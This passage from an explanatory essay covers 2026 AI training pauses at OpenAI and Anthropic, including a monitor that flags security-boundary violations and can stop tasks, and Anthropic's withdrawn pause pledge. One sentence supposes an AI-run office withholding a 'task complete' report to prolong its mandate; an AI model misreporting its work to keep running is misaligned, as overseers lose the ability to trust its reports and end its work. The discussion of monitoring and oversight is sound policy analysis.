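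OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on August 28 after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

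In September a configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The company disclosed this on October 23.

These pauses show that a large developer can stop much of its most important work at short notice, even when the delay is expensive. They are weaker evidence about deadlines, because OpenAI kept its staff, money and computers throughout and always intended to restart. It also chose the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them, and the public learned of the October restart three weeks after it happened. An organization with a real end date would need someone else to decide whether it could restart.

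One of OpenAI's new rules works like a very short sunset clause. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is the default, but a person still has to do it. For customers who connect to Astra through their own software, OpenAI planned to have the monitor stop a suspicious task automatically. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the activity being monitored.

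### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this commitment, which it had never used, in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One board member compared the old rule to "tying [ourselves] to the mast," according to Semafor.

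The old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote had let the company lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. An AI-run office whose mandate ended when it reported its task complete could have a similar reason not to make that report.

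Williams and Freund thought an honest change was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worried that Anthropic would now be judging its own compliance. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the fifth version in less than five months.

The company did slow down later, without a pledge. In August, as OpenAI paused, Anthropic said its own most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and it had moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January,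 a six-week delay according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. So a company can withdraw a promise to pause and still slow down later when its leaders think the risk justifies it. In these cases, the leaders' judgment seems to have mattered more than the written rule.

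Amodei still considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants laws that control its pace. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's proposal would let regulators block a company from training or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk. For now, the company makes that decision. Amodei said Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January," according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).
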